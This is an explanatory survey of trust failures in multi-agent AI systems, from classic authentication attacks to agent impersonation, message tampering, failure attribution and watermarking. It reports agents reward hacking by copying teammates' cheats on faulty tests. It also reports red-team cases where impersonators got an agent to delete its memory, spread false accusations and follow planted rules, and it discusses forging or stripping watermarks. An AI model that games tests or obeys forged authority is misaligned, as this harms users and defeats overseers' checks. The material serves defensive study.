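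Kim and colleagues' results show that using different models isn't always enough. Giving the reviewers different evidence may help more. For example, one could look up Alice's approval in the approvals database while another asks the warehouse whether the parcel came back. A forged note in the order file would then be less likely to mislead both.

### Mistakes that spread

Agents that start out independent may not stay that way once they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. They were instructed not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete.

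In most of the experiments, the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Even when a cheat was marked as rejected, the record included its working code, which passed the faulty test.

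Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid didn't decide at random which neighbours would cheat.

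Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to refunds. But if an agent can copy a bad shortcut from a correctly identified teammate, the number of faulty agents can grow while the group is working, whereas the theorems assume a fixed limit on that number.

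Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

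The harness can hold a vote by collecting every agent's answer before showing any agent the others' answers. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a single misinformed agent could persuade others during a debate, but the others outvoted it in a simple majority vote. The size of this effect varies. In *MADBench* (2026), at most 3.3% of honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, even when three of the five debaters were colluding to mislead them. The attackers still changed the final answer in 28.3% of cases. Collecting votes separately prevents persuasion, but it can't help when most of the voters are dishonest or have read the same forged note.

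## How has trust between computers, and between AI agents, failed before?

In most of the experiments on group agreement, every message carried its true sender's name, but real systems have often got the name wrong. Engineers have been finding these errors for more than forty years, and AI agents have repeated some of them.

### An old key that still works

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978), Needham and Schroeder described how two computers can start a private conversation with the help of a server that both trust. They assumed that an intruder could alter, copy or replay any message on the network. In one version of their protocol, each computer shares a long-term secret key with the server. If the support agent wanted to talk to the payments agent, their harnesses would do the following:

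1. The support agent sends the server both agents' names and a nonce.
2. The server creates a *session key*, a temporary key for this conversation, and sends it back with the nonce, encrypted for the support agent. It encloses a *ticket*, which contains the session key and the support agent's name, encrypted with the payments agent's long-term key.
3. The support agent forwards the ticket to the payments agent.
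4. The payments agent decrypts the ticket and replies with its own nonce, encrypted with the session key.
5. The support agent subtracts one from that nonce, encrypts the result with the session key and sends it back, which shows that it has the key.

The nonce in step 2 lets the support agent verify that the server's answer is new. The ticket contains nothing comparable, so the payments agent can't tell whether the server made it a second ago or last year. In 1981, Denning and Sacco described an attack that exploits this. An attacker who has recorded an old ticket and later finds its session key, perhaps in a log file, can send the ticket again and answer the challenge correctly. *Authentication Revisited* notes the critics' point that such an attacker could go on posing as the original speaker indefinitely.

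The protocol relied on old session keys staying secret. Paulson explains in *Proving Security Protocols Correct* that systems create too many session keys to guard each one as closely as a long-term key. He warns that an old session key may seem safe but isn't worth the risk.

In *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, Denning and Sacco proposed adding the time to these messages, which also made steps 4 and 5 unnecessary. Kerberos, which builds on the same protocol, uses timestamps to remove the flaw, as Abadi and Needham explain in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (1996). The payments agent can instead supply a nonce before the support agent contacts the server, and the server can put it in the ticket.

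### Lowe's attack

Needham and Schroeder also published a public-key version of their protocol. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) showed that an intruder could use the protocol to pose as someone else. Burrows and colleagues had missed this attack when they analysed the protocol with their logic.

The protocol uses public keys for encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key, but only her private key can decrypt it. If both sides already have the right public keys, three messages remain:

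1. Alice's software sends the payments agent a nonce and her name, encrypted for the payments agent.
2. The payments agent returns her nonce along with one of its own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice's software returns the payments agent's nonce, encrypted for the payments agent.

The protocol relies on two plausible inferences. Whoever returns Alice's nonce must be the payments agent, because only that agent can read it in the first message. Whoever returns the other nonce must be Alice, because only she can read the second message.

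Now suppose that Alice's software starts a conversation with a courier company's agent, which turns out to be hostile. Let A be her nonce and P the payments agent's nonce. The courier's agent runs two conversations at once:

| Step | From | To | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Courier | A, "Alice" | Courier |
| 2 | Courier, posing as Alice | Payments agent | A, "Alice" | Payments agent |
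| 3 | Payments agent | Alice, but the courier intercepts it | A, P | Alice |
| 4 | Courier | Alice | The message from step 3, unopened | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Courier | P | Courier |
| 6 | Courier, posing as Alice | Payments agent | P | Payments agent |

The courier's agent can't decrypt the message it intercepts in step 3, so it gets Alice's software to do it. Her software expects a message containing her nonce and a new one from the courier, and this message fits. It decrypts the message and sends P to the courier. After step 6, the payments agent concludes that it is talking to Alice, although she never contacted it.

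The damage can continue after the exchange. Only the two parties were supposed to know the nonces, so people had suggested including them in later messages as proof of identity. In Lowe's example, the victim is a bank, and the intruder uses both nonces to order a transfer of £1,000 from the customer's account to the intruder's.

The courier's agent was an ordinary user of the network with a valid key, and it did not break any encryption or steal any keys. The protocol failed because it relied on the assumption that whoever Alice chose to talk to would keep her nonce secret.

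In Lowe's repair, the payments agent adds its own name to the encrypted message in step 3. When the courier's agent forwards that message, Alice's software checks for the courier's name, finds the payments agent's instead, and stops. The courier's agent can't change the name because it can't decrypt the message.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) used an automatic checker to find the attack, seventeen years after Needham and Schroeder published the original protocol. He used the same checker to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system, then proved that this result extends to systems of any size.

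### Putting the names inside the message

Lowe's repair follows advice from Abadi and Needham, who write that if a message's meaning depends on who a principal is, "it is prudent to mention the principal's name explicitly in the message."

They found the same mistake in a protocol by Denning and Sacco themselves. In that protocol, Alice signs a new session key and the time, then encrypts the signed text for the recipient. If she sends one of these messages to the courier's agent, that agent can decrypt it and encrypt her signed text again for the payments agent. The signature is valid and the timestamp is recent, so the payments agent accepts the key as one Alice made for the two of them. The courier's agent also has the key and can read anything the payments agent encrypts with it. Alice can prevent this by signing a statement that names both parties, such as "this key is for Alice and the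 courier".

An early version of SSL, the protocol that secured web connections before TLS, had a similar flaw that kept the server from reliably telling which client it was talking to. Abadi and Needham found the flaw, and Netscape then fixed it. They say that naming principals would have prevented several published errors, but they don't promise that it makes a protocol secure.

More generally, they advise that a message's meaning should depend only on its content. Agents that converse in ordinary language often ignore this. If the payments agent asks Alice about two refunds and she signs "Yes, go ahead", a relay can attach her answer to either refund. A signed approval should therefore name Alice, the payments agent, the order and the amount.

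### The confused deputy

Some failures occur even when the system identifies everyone correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics on how people used a programming language. To let the compiler save these statistics, the company gave it permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also contained billing records.

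Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. The operating system applied the company's permission to every request the compiler made, including those it made on a user's behalf. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy recalls that the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen *ands* and *ors*.

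He preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With this design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing records has no capability for them to pass on, so the user can't trick the compiler into overwriting those records.

The payments agent is a deputy too. If its harness checks only whether the agent may use the bank, anyone who can send the agent a request can use its authority. A macaroon for $120 on order 81 applies Hardy's fix, because the authority comes with the request.

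The repair works less well when a language model is the deputy. The compiler's programmers could decide once which capability to use for each file, but the support agent's model may choose which permission to attach each time it acts, and a customer's email can influence that choice.

### One attacker, many members

Voting relies on different names belonging to different voters. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard this is to ensure among strangers on a network. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Signatures don't prevent it, because an attacker can generate as many keys as it likes.

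A group could require each newcomer to do something demanding, such as solve a computing puzzle within a minute. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as a hundred members. The group also has to test everyone at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and add identities without limit.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker who controls three accepted identities can admit any number of others.

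Douceur concluded that large networks need an authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gave no method for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. A company can easily ensure that each of its own agents has only one identity because it knows how many agents it runs. This is much harder for agents from the open web, where even a person whom an authority has checked may run hundreds.

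### A certificate authority loses control

Relying on an authority creates another risk. DigiNotar was a Dutch company whose certificates browsers around the world accepted as proof of a website's identity. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, investigated how an intruder came to issue certificates in its name:

- **June 17, 2011:** The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers.
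- **July 1:** The intruder reached the separate network that contained the certificate servers.
- **July 10:** The intruder issued the first false certificate.
- **July 19:** DigiNotar detected the breach and began revoking the false certificates it knew about.
- **August 28:** Someone published a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked.

For weeks in 2011, attackers used a fraudulent google.com certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The victims' browsers accepted the certificate because it had a valid signature from DigiNotar, a certificate authority the attackers had hacked.

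DigiNotar kept its signing keys in protected hardware. The intruder controlled the servers that sent certificates to that hardware for signing, and could use any active key without extracting it. A hijacked agent can exploit its signing service in the same way.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, most of which the company stored on the compromised servers. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from those servers. The rules for certificate authorities required DigiNotar to revoke all of those certificates and software makers to stop trusting the company.

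Public certificate logs later addressed part of this problem. They use the Merkle trees described earlier, which let other organisations check that nobody has removed an entry. A browser can reject a certificate without proof of logging, and Google can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. A hijacked authority can still issue a false certificate, but the logs make it hard to use one for weeks without the owner of the name finding out.

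Agents that identify each other by certificates depend on the certificates' issuers in the same way. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that a compromised certificate authority could let attackers pose as trusted agents. A company could log every certificate it issues to an agent, so that the payments team would notice a second one for "support agent".

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. In early 2026, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that outsiders could post as any agent on the site. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaw, which its *Hacking Moltbook* describes in detail.

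Each agent identified itself to Moltbook with an API key. The site kept the keys for all 1.5 million agents in a database without working access rules, so anyone on the internet could read them and use them to post as any agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, so words an agent hadn't written could appear under its name. The database contained private messages too, and in some of them agents had shared keys for other services.

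Moltbook closed the gaps in about three hours, with help from Wiz. After the first fix, outsiders could no longer read the keys but could still edit posts, and Wiz changed one to prove it. Restricting access to a key doesn't stop someone who has already copied it, because the copy works until the site replaces the key.

Moltbook treated possession of a key as proof of identity but left the keys where anyone could find them. This failure had nothing to do with language models. Even if the site had stored the keys safely, it could have altered posts. Readers could have detected such changes if agents had signed their posts with keys that the site never held.

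The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register and had no way to verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. This made its votes easy to manipulate. If 100 independent agents voted on a post, an owner with 88 agents could add 88 more votes, or 47% of the total.

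### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, the person who had set it up and was supposed to control it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave.

One agent, Ash, refused a researcher's requests for private information and said to ask its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which never changes, was not Chris's.

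The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, and accepted the name without checking the ID. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files containing its memory and instructions, changed its name and gave someone else administrative access. In a later test, another researcher posed as Chris in the same way and told Ash to warn all its contacts about a supposedly dangerous man. Ash emailed the false accusation, and within minutes several people wrote to ask about it.

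In another attack, which didn't involve a false name, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution", a set of rules for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher then added holidays on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed these rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

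A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, two agents running Claude Opus 4.6, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe the email, but they checked it by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was still him. An impostor in control of that account would also have said yes. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on the same account.

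One agent also lost track of its own identity. It read its earlier messages in a shared channel, thought they came from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare the two. This resembles Dwyer's cases of Claude mistaking its own words for a user's, except that here the agent invented another speaker.

The agents resisted many other attacks. One agent rejected more than a dozen attempts to claim authority through fake system tags, and several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The three successful attacks on Ash all involved one model, Kimi K2.5. They show that such attacks can succeed, but not how often.

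### Changing messages on the way

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a more traditional attack. The attacker could read and alter the messages sent to one agent in a team but couldn't control any of the agents. A language model wrote the altered messages and adjusted its approach based on the team's responses.

The attacker tried either to make the team produce a particular wrong result or to make it refuse the task. On multiple-choice questions, the wrong result was an altered answer, and on programming tasks it was an unwanted extra function. The table shows the success rates for teams of GPT-4o agents built with the AutoGen software:

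| How the agents were connected | Altered answers to biology questions | Unwanted function in a program | Refusal to answer biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| In a tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Everyone to everyone | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| At random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

In a chain, each agent hears only from the one before it, so no agent can compare the altered message with another account. When all the agents could talk to each other, they often noticed a wrong answer, but this protected them much less when the altered messages went to the last speaker. In a group of three, altering the messages to the second speaker changed the answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the third. Discussion did little to keep the extra function out of the program, perhaps because the program still worked.

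He and colleagues also attacked two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent's messages they altered. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45–69% of the time when they altered messages from the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never when they altered messages from the chief executive or the chief product officer. They attribute the difference to ChatDev's fixed goals and outputs for each stage, which give the early roles no way to add code.

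GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But signature checks in the harness would have stopped this attack regardless of the model.

### Which failures have a known repair?

One way to sort these cases is to suppose that the model believes everything it reads and ask whether ordinary code could still have prevented the damage:

| Failure | What ordinary code could do | What could still go wrong |
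|---|---|---|
| Anyone could post as a Moltbook agent | Enforce access rules and check signatures on posts | A correctly signed post can contain a prompt injection |
| Ash obeyed a false "Chris" | Compare the user ID with the owner's before any privileged action | Text from others can mislead Ash while it works for the real Chris |
| Ash followed an edited constitution | Compare the document's digest with a version the owner approved | The owner can approve harmful rules without noticing |
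| Doug and Mira asked the suspect account | Require confirmation through a second channel registered in advance | An attacker can take over both channels |
| An attacker altered messages between agents | Reject messages without a valid signature | A hijacked teammate can sign the same text |

Most of these failures therefore repeat old errors. Shapira and colleagues, however, argue that the attacks on Ash exploit a structural weakness that authentication would not remove, which is that a model reads instructions and data as one stream of text. This is true of how Ash identifies a speaker, but the harness could still have read the user ID directly from Discord and blocked the deletion of the files. Shapira and colleagues themselves suggest giving the agent its owner's fixed ID, though they note that other platforms may not offer one.

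The last column of the table contains the failures that depend on persuasion. In experiments by He and colleagues, when all the agents could talk to each other, the least persuasive wording of the attack changed 13.6% of the biology answers and the most persuasive changed 43.9%.

In another incident, Ash had published the names of several researchers without asking them, and one of them, Alex, complained. Ash offered to remove the name, but Alex rejected this and each later offer as not enough. Ash went on to delete the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. It changed its mind as soon as Chris told it that it could stay. Checking Alex's identity would have made no difference, because Alex was not impersonating anyone and had a genuine complaint. The harness could have required Chris's permission before Ash deleted its memories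 or left the server, but deciding how much Ash owed Alex would still have required judgement.

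## Can anyone work out afterwards which agent said what?

Suppose the payments agent has refunded $120 on order 81, and Alice says she never approved it. An investigator may have a full log of what the agents read and wrote, a partial log, or only their final text.

### Who wrote it and whose mistake it was

With a full log, the investigator can look up who wrote a message, provided that the harness recorded the senders correctly and nobody has changed the log since. Finding out whose message caused the failure takes judgement, even when the log is perfect. Suppose it shows three steps:

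1. A triage agent reads a forged note in a customer's email and reports that Alice approved the refund.
2. The support agent repeats this to the payments agent.
3. The payments agent, whose job includes checking approvals, pays without checking.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest, which here is the triage agent's report. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, make an exception when a later agent was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. They blame that agent instead, which here is the payments agent. The investigator therefore has to choose a definition before assigning blame.

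### How often do models find the culprit?

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and the researchers tested whether GPT-4o could identify both. It identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the decisive step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the decisive step.

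Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of the benchmark. The table shows the best score in each category. Short logs have at most ten steps.

| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
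| Without reading the log | 29% | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, best method (2025) | 53% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Best of five models (2026) | 67% | 52% | 82% | 39% |

The first row shows a baseline that picks the agent at random. For the step, it always picks the first one in a short log and the last one in a long log, following rules that Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule on long logs.

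The 2026 scores appear to come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores are still far too low for assigning blame, since even the best model named the wrong agent in a third of the short logs. Specialised methods haven't clearly done better. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces an error back from the point where it became visible. Depending on the model, it found the exact step in up to 52% of short logs and 31% of long ones.

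Attribution is difficult partly because the correct answer is often unclear. The three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of them. The logs also contain only what the agents wrote, not what they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. In the refund example, such a log wouldn't show whether the triage agent invented Alice's approval or read about it in an email.

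Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete logs. With everything available, their method named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these rates fell to 54% and 17%. A company that wants to investigate failures should therefore save what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. The benchmark Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out its single-agent runs because models already find nearly all of those errors. Errors that arise naturally in long runs seem to be much harder to find. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the best method, using the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the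 exact step in less than a quarter of cases.

### Testing a suspect by running the task again

An investigator can test a suspected cause by correcting that step and letting the agents continue from there. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent finish the task. It does this five times with the new action and five times with the original one, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any correction. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the correction and one of five without it, the correction scores 60 points.

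The best of 13 models averaged 51 points over 62 failures, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. A high score shows only that a correction works, not that the corrected step was the original cause. In the refund example, making the payments agent check the approval would prevent the loss, but the false claim would still have come from the customer's email.

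This method requires an environment that the investigator can restore. The investigator can't repeat a bank transfer as an experiment, so the company would need a simulated bank. Even in software, exact repetition can fail because programs produce random values. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) could exactly replay 70 of 94 coding runs.

Some failures also have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 11%. Across other agents and tasks, the share with such an action ranged from 0% to 87%. In most of the remaining customer-service runs, the agent stopped too early. By convention, the step labelled as the cause of an early stop is the one where the agent gave up, usually the last. A rule that always picked the last step therefore matched 67–96% of the labels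 in several sets of runs, without using any of their content.

### Letting the agents vote

The agents that did the work can also judge who was at fault. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent reviews the log, assesses its own work and the others', and votes privately. On 121 Who&When failures, agents running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly identified the agent at fault 58% of the time, compared with 31% for a single judge using the same model. These agents also questioned each other before voting, but this didn't significantly improve the results.

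In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, sharing opinions before the vote lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points for two of the three models tested. The logs contained a harmless oddity in one analyst's data, and many agents added that analyst to their votes after reading each other's reports.

When one agent sabotaged the job it appeared to be doing, the group's votes also identified that agent in only 3 of 51 runs. An investigator who suspects deliberate harm therefore can't rely on the group's verdict to clear anyone.

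### When only the final text survives

People often copy an agent team's report into an email or document without the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover which agent wrote each part. The method, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), gives each agent a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in its word choice that a program with the right key can detect.

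A language model gives every possible next token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. IET slightly changes these scores in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text. Suppose that after the word "Alice", the support agent's model is equally likely to write "approved" or "authorised". The agent's key assigns +1 to "authorised" and −1 to "approved". If the program adds half of each value to that word's score, the chance of "authorised" rises from 50% to 73%. After a different word, the key might assign +1 to "approved" instead, so the agent doesn't obviously overuse either word.

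To find out who wrote "Alice authorised the refund this morning", an auditor uses each agent's key to look up the value of every word after the first:

| Word | Support agent's key | Billing agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| authorised | +1 | −1 |
| the | −1 | +1 |
| refund | +1 | −1 |
| this | +1 | +1 |
| morning | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The support agent is the better match, but five words are weak evidence. Unwatermarked text would match a given key at least this well about 19% of the time. If 45 of 64 words had the value +1, the chance would be roughly 1 in 1,000. The real method uses graded values instead of +1 and −1, and averages them over 64 tokens at a time. Where the best-matching key changes, the program infers that another agent started writing.

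Nian and colleagues tested this on teams of four to six agents, all running the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. IET assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 74–84% for two existing watermarks adapted to give each agent its own key. Adding the keys of eight agents that had written nothing made almost no difference. The watermark had no significant effect on the models' accuracy at arithmetic and school maths, although those tests used only 100 problems each.

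The method works only if every agent applies its watermark while writing, so the operator needs control over how the model chooses tokens. The method also needs text that could have been worded differently. A message such as "Pay $120 on order 81" leaves the model almost no choice, so it carries hardly any signal. For the same reason, someone could change $12 to $120 in a long watermarked report without noticeably affecting the result, whereas a signature would expose the change.

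*TRACE* (2026) discusses watermarks in an agent's actions, such as which tool it uses, instead of in its words. Actions offer even less room for a watermark than words do, since tasks in one set involved about 1.4 usable decisions each and tasks in another involved 23 to 25.

### Does the signal survive editing?

Nian and colleagues measured how much ordinary editing reduced IET's accuracy:

| Change to the text | Drop in accuracy |
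|---|---|
| Removing a quarter of the text | 0.6% |
| Translating it into French and back | 2.4% |
| Translating it into Chinese and back | 5.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the passages with text without a watermark | 5.6% |

These tests gave the program the boundaries of each agent's passage. It would probably do worse if it also had to find those boundaries in edited text. The translations also preserved much of the original wording, so they provide little evidence of how well the program would handle a thorough paraphrase.

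Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery of the watermark, which they place outside the scope of their work. They acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases the signal. A billing agent could try to hide its part by having another model that has no key reword its paragraphs.

### Guessing from style

Without keys, an investigator can only look for differences in how the agents write. Nian and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 the combined text, told them how many agents had written it, and asked them to divide it up by agent. The models assigned 19–32% of tokens correctly, not much better than the 17–25% expected from guessing. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent assigned 73–77% correctly.

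Such profiles can reflect subject matter as well as style. If one agent writes about warehouse stock and another about refunds, the topic may reveal which one wrote a message, even though they share a model. Ten copies of the same reviewing agent would offer almost no such clue. Agents that run on different models may be easier to tell apart, and Canale and Soulis note that the style of the agent doing the work is visible in its log.

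*Know Thyself?* found that telling models apart is hard too. Style is also easy to fake, since anyone can instruct a model to write like the support agent. Style can suggest whom to investigate, but it can't prove authorship.

### What could someone still forge or deny?

| Evidence | What it can show | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | Which key signed this exact text | Claim that a thief used the key |
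| Unsigned log | What the harness recorded | Change a sender's name or delete a message, with access to the log |
| A model's or the agents' verdict | Who probably caused the failure | Sabotage the task while appearing to do it properly |
| Rerunning the task | Whether a correction would have prevented the failure | Supply a false record of the starting state |
| Watermark | Whose key influenced the wording | Write without the watermark, reword the text or use another agent's key |
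| Style | Whose writing the text resembles | Imitate another agent |

Watermarks, like message authentication codes, are easier to deny than signatures because the auditor needs the agent's secret key to check them. *TrajMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for coding agents, says of its shared key K: "Any holder of K can produce a valid mark for any label." If the support agent's watermark appears in a damaging paragraph, the agent's operator can claim that the auditor put it there, and the auditor can't disprove this from the watermark alone.

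The operator may also hold the keys of all its agents. It could then protect the support agent by marking a paragraph that agent wrote with the billing agent's key, or by giving both agents the same key. The keys must be hard to guess. Nian and colleagues numbered their agents' watermarks consecutively from 42, which is fine for measuring accuracy but would be unsafe in practice.

A missing watermark doesn't rule out an agent either, because the agent may have written without it or someone may have removed it later. *TRACE* argues that attribution is worthless if whoever holds the log can remove the watermark undetected.

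Even a genuine watermark doesn't show where an idea came from. If the support agent reads the customer's forged note and reports in its own words that Alice approved the refund, the sentence carries the support agent's watermark, even though the customer made up the claim. If the support agent instead copies a sentence from the triage agent word for word, it doesn't choose the words, so the sentence probably keeps the triage agent's watermark, even though the support agent decided to send it. In both cases, the detector correctly identifies whose key influenced the wording. To trace the claim, the investigator needs a record of what each agent had read before it wrote.
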